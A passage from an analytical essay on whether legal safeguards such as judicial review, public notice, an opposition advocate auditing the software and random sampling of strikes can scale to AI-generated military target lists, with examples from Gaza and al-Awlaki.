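In both cases, the review takes 40 working days for each person spared, so the length of the list is no reason to give each person on it less protection. A longer list does increase the total work, and no army is likely to find 3,700 trained reviewers in a month. An army could cut the review to 20 minutes a file, which would take about 77 reviewers, but they would probably catch far fewer than half of the mistakes.

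Some safeguards cannot work at this scale. D'Errico wants a judge to review any planned drone strike on an American citizen. That is feasible because such strikes are rare. When D'Errico was writing in 2018, al-Awlaki was the only citizen whom a president had publicly admitted killing on purpose. No court could review thousands of names a month. Full hearings after every strike are just as unrealistic in a large campaign, especially where investigators cannot reach the sites. Whether a duty to consider arrest is feasible depends more on who controls the territory than on the number of names.

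Public notice works equally well for any number of people. A government can announce which groups it is fighting and which kinds of help make a civilian a target, without publishing the predictors in its software. A clerk in Gaza's civil administration could then at least know whether the army considered his job a reason to kill him.

An opposition advocate could also be useful if he examined the software instead of each name. He could ask why the training data included civil defense workers, how the error rate changes when commanders lower the threshold, and whether "accurate" meant that a person was affiliated with Hamas or that he was a fighter. Correcting one of these problems could take thousands of civilians off the list at once. Investigators could examine a random sample of strikes in depth each week, provided they had the power to suspend the software when they found too many mistakes.

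These checks on the system lower the average risk, but an officer cannot use them to determine whether Anton carries rockets. An army that gave each person the kind of review Pearlstein proposes for al-Awlaki could strike only as many named people as its advocates could properly examine. Twenty reviewers spending two days on each file could handle about 200 names a month. Many real fighters would survive as a result, and some of them would kill people whom a faster process might have saved.
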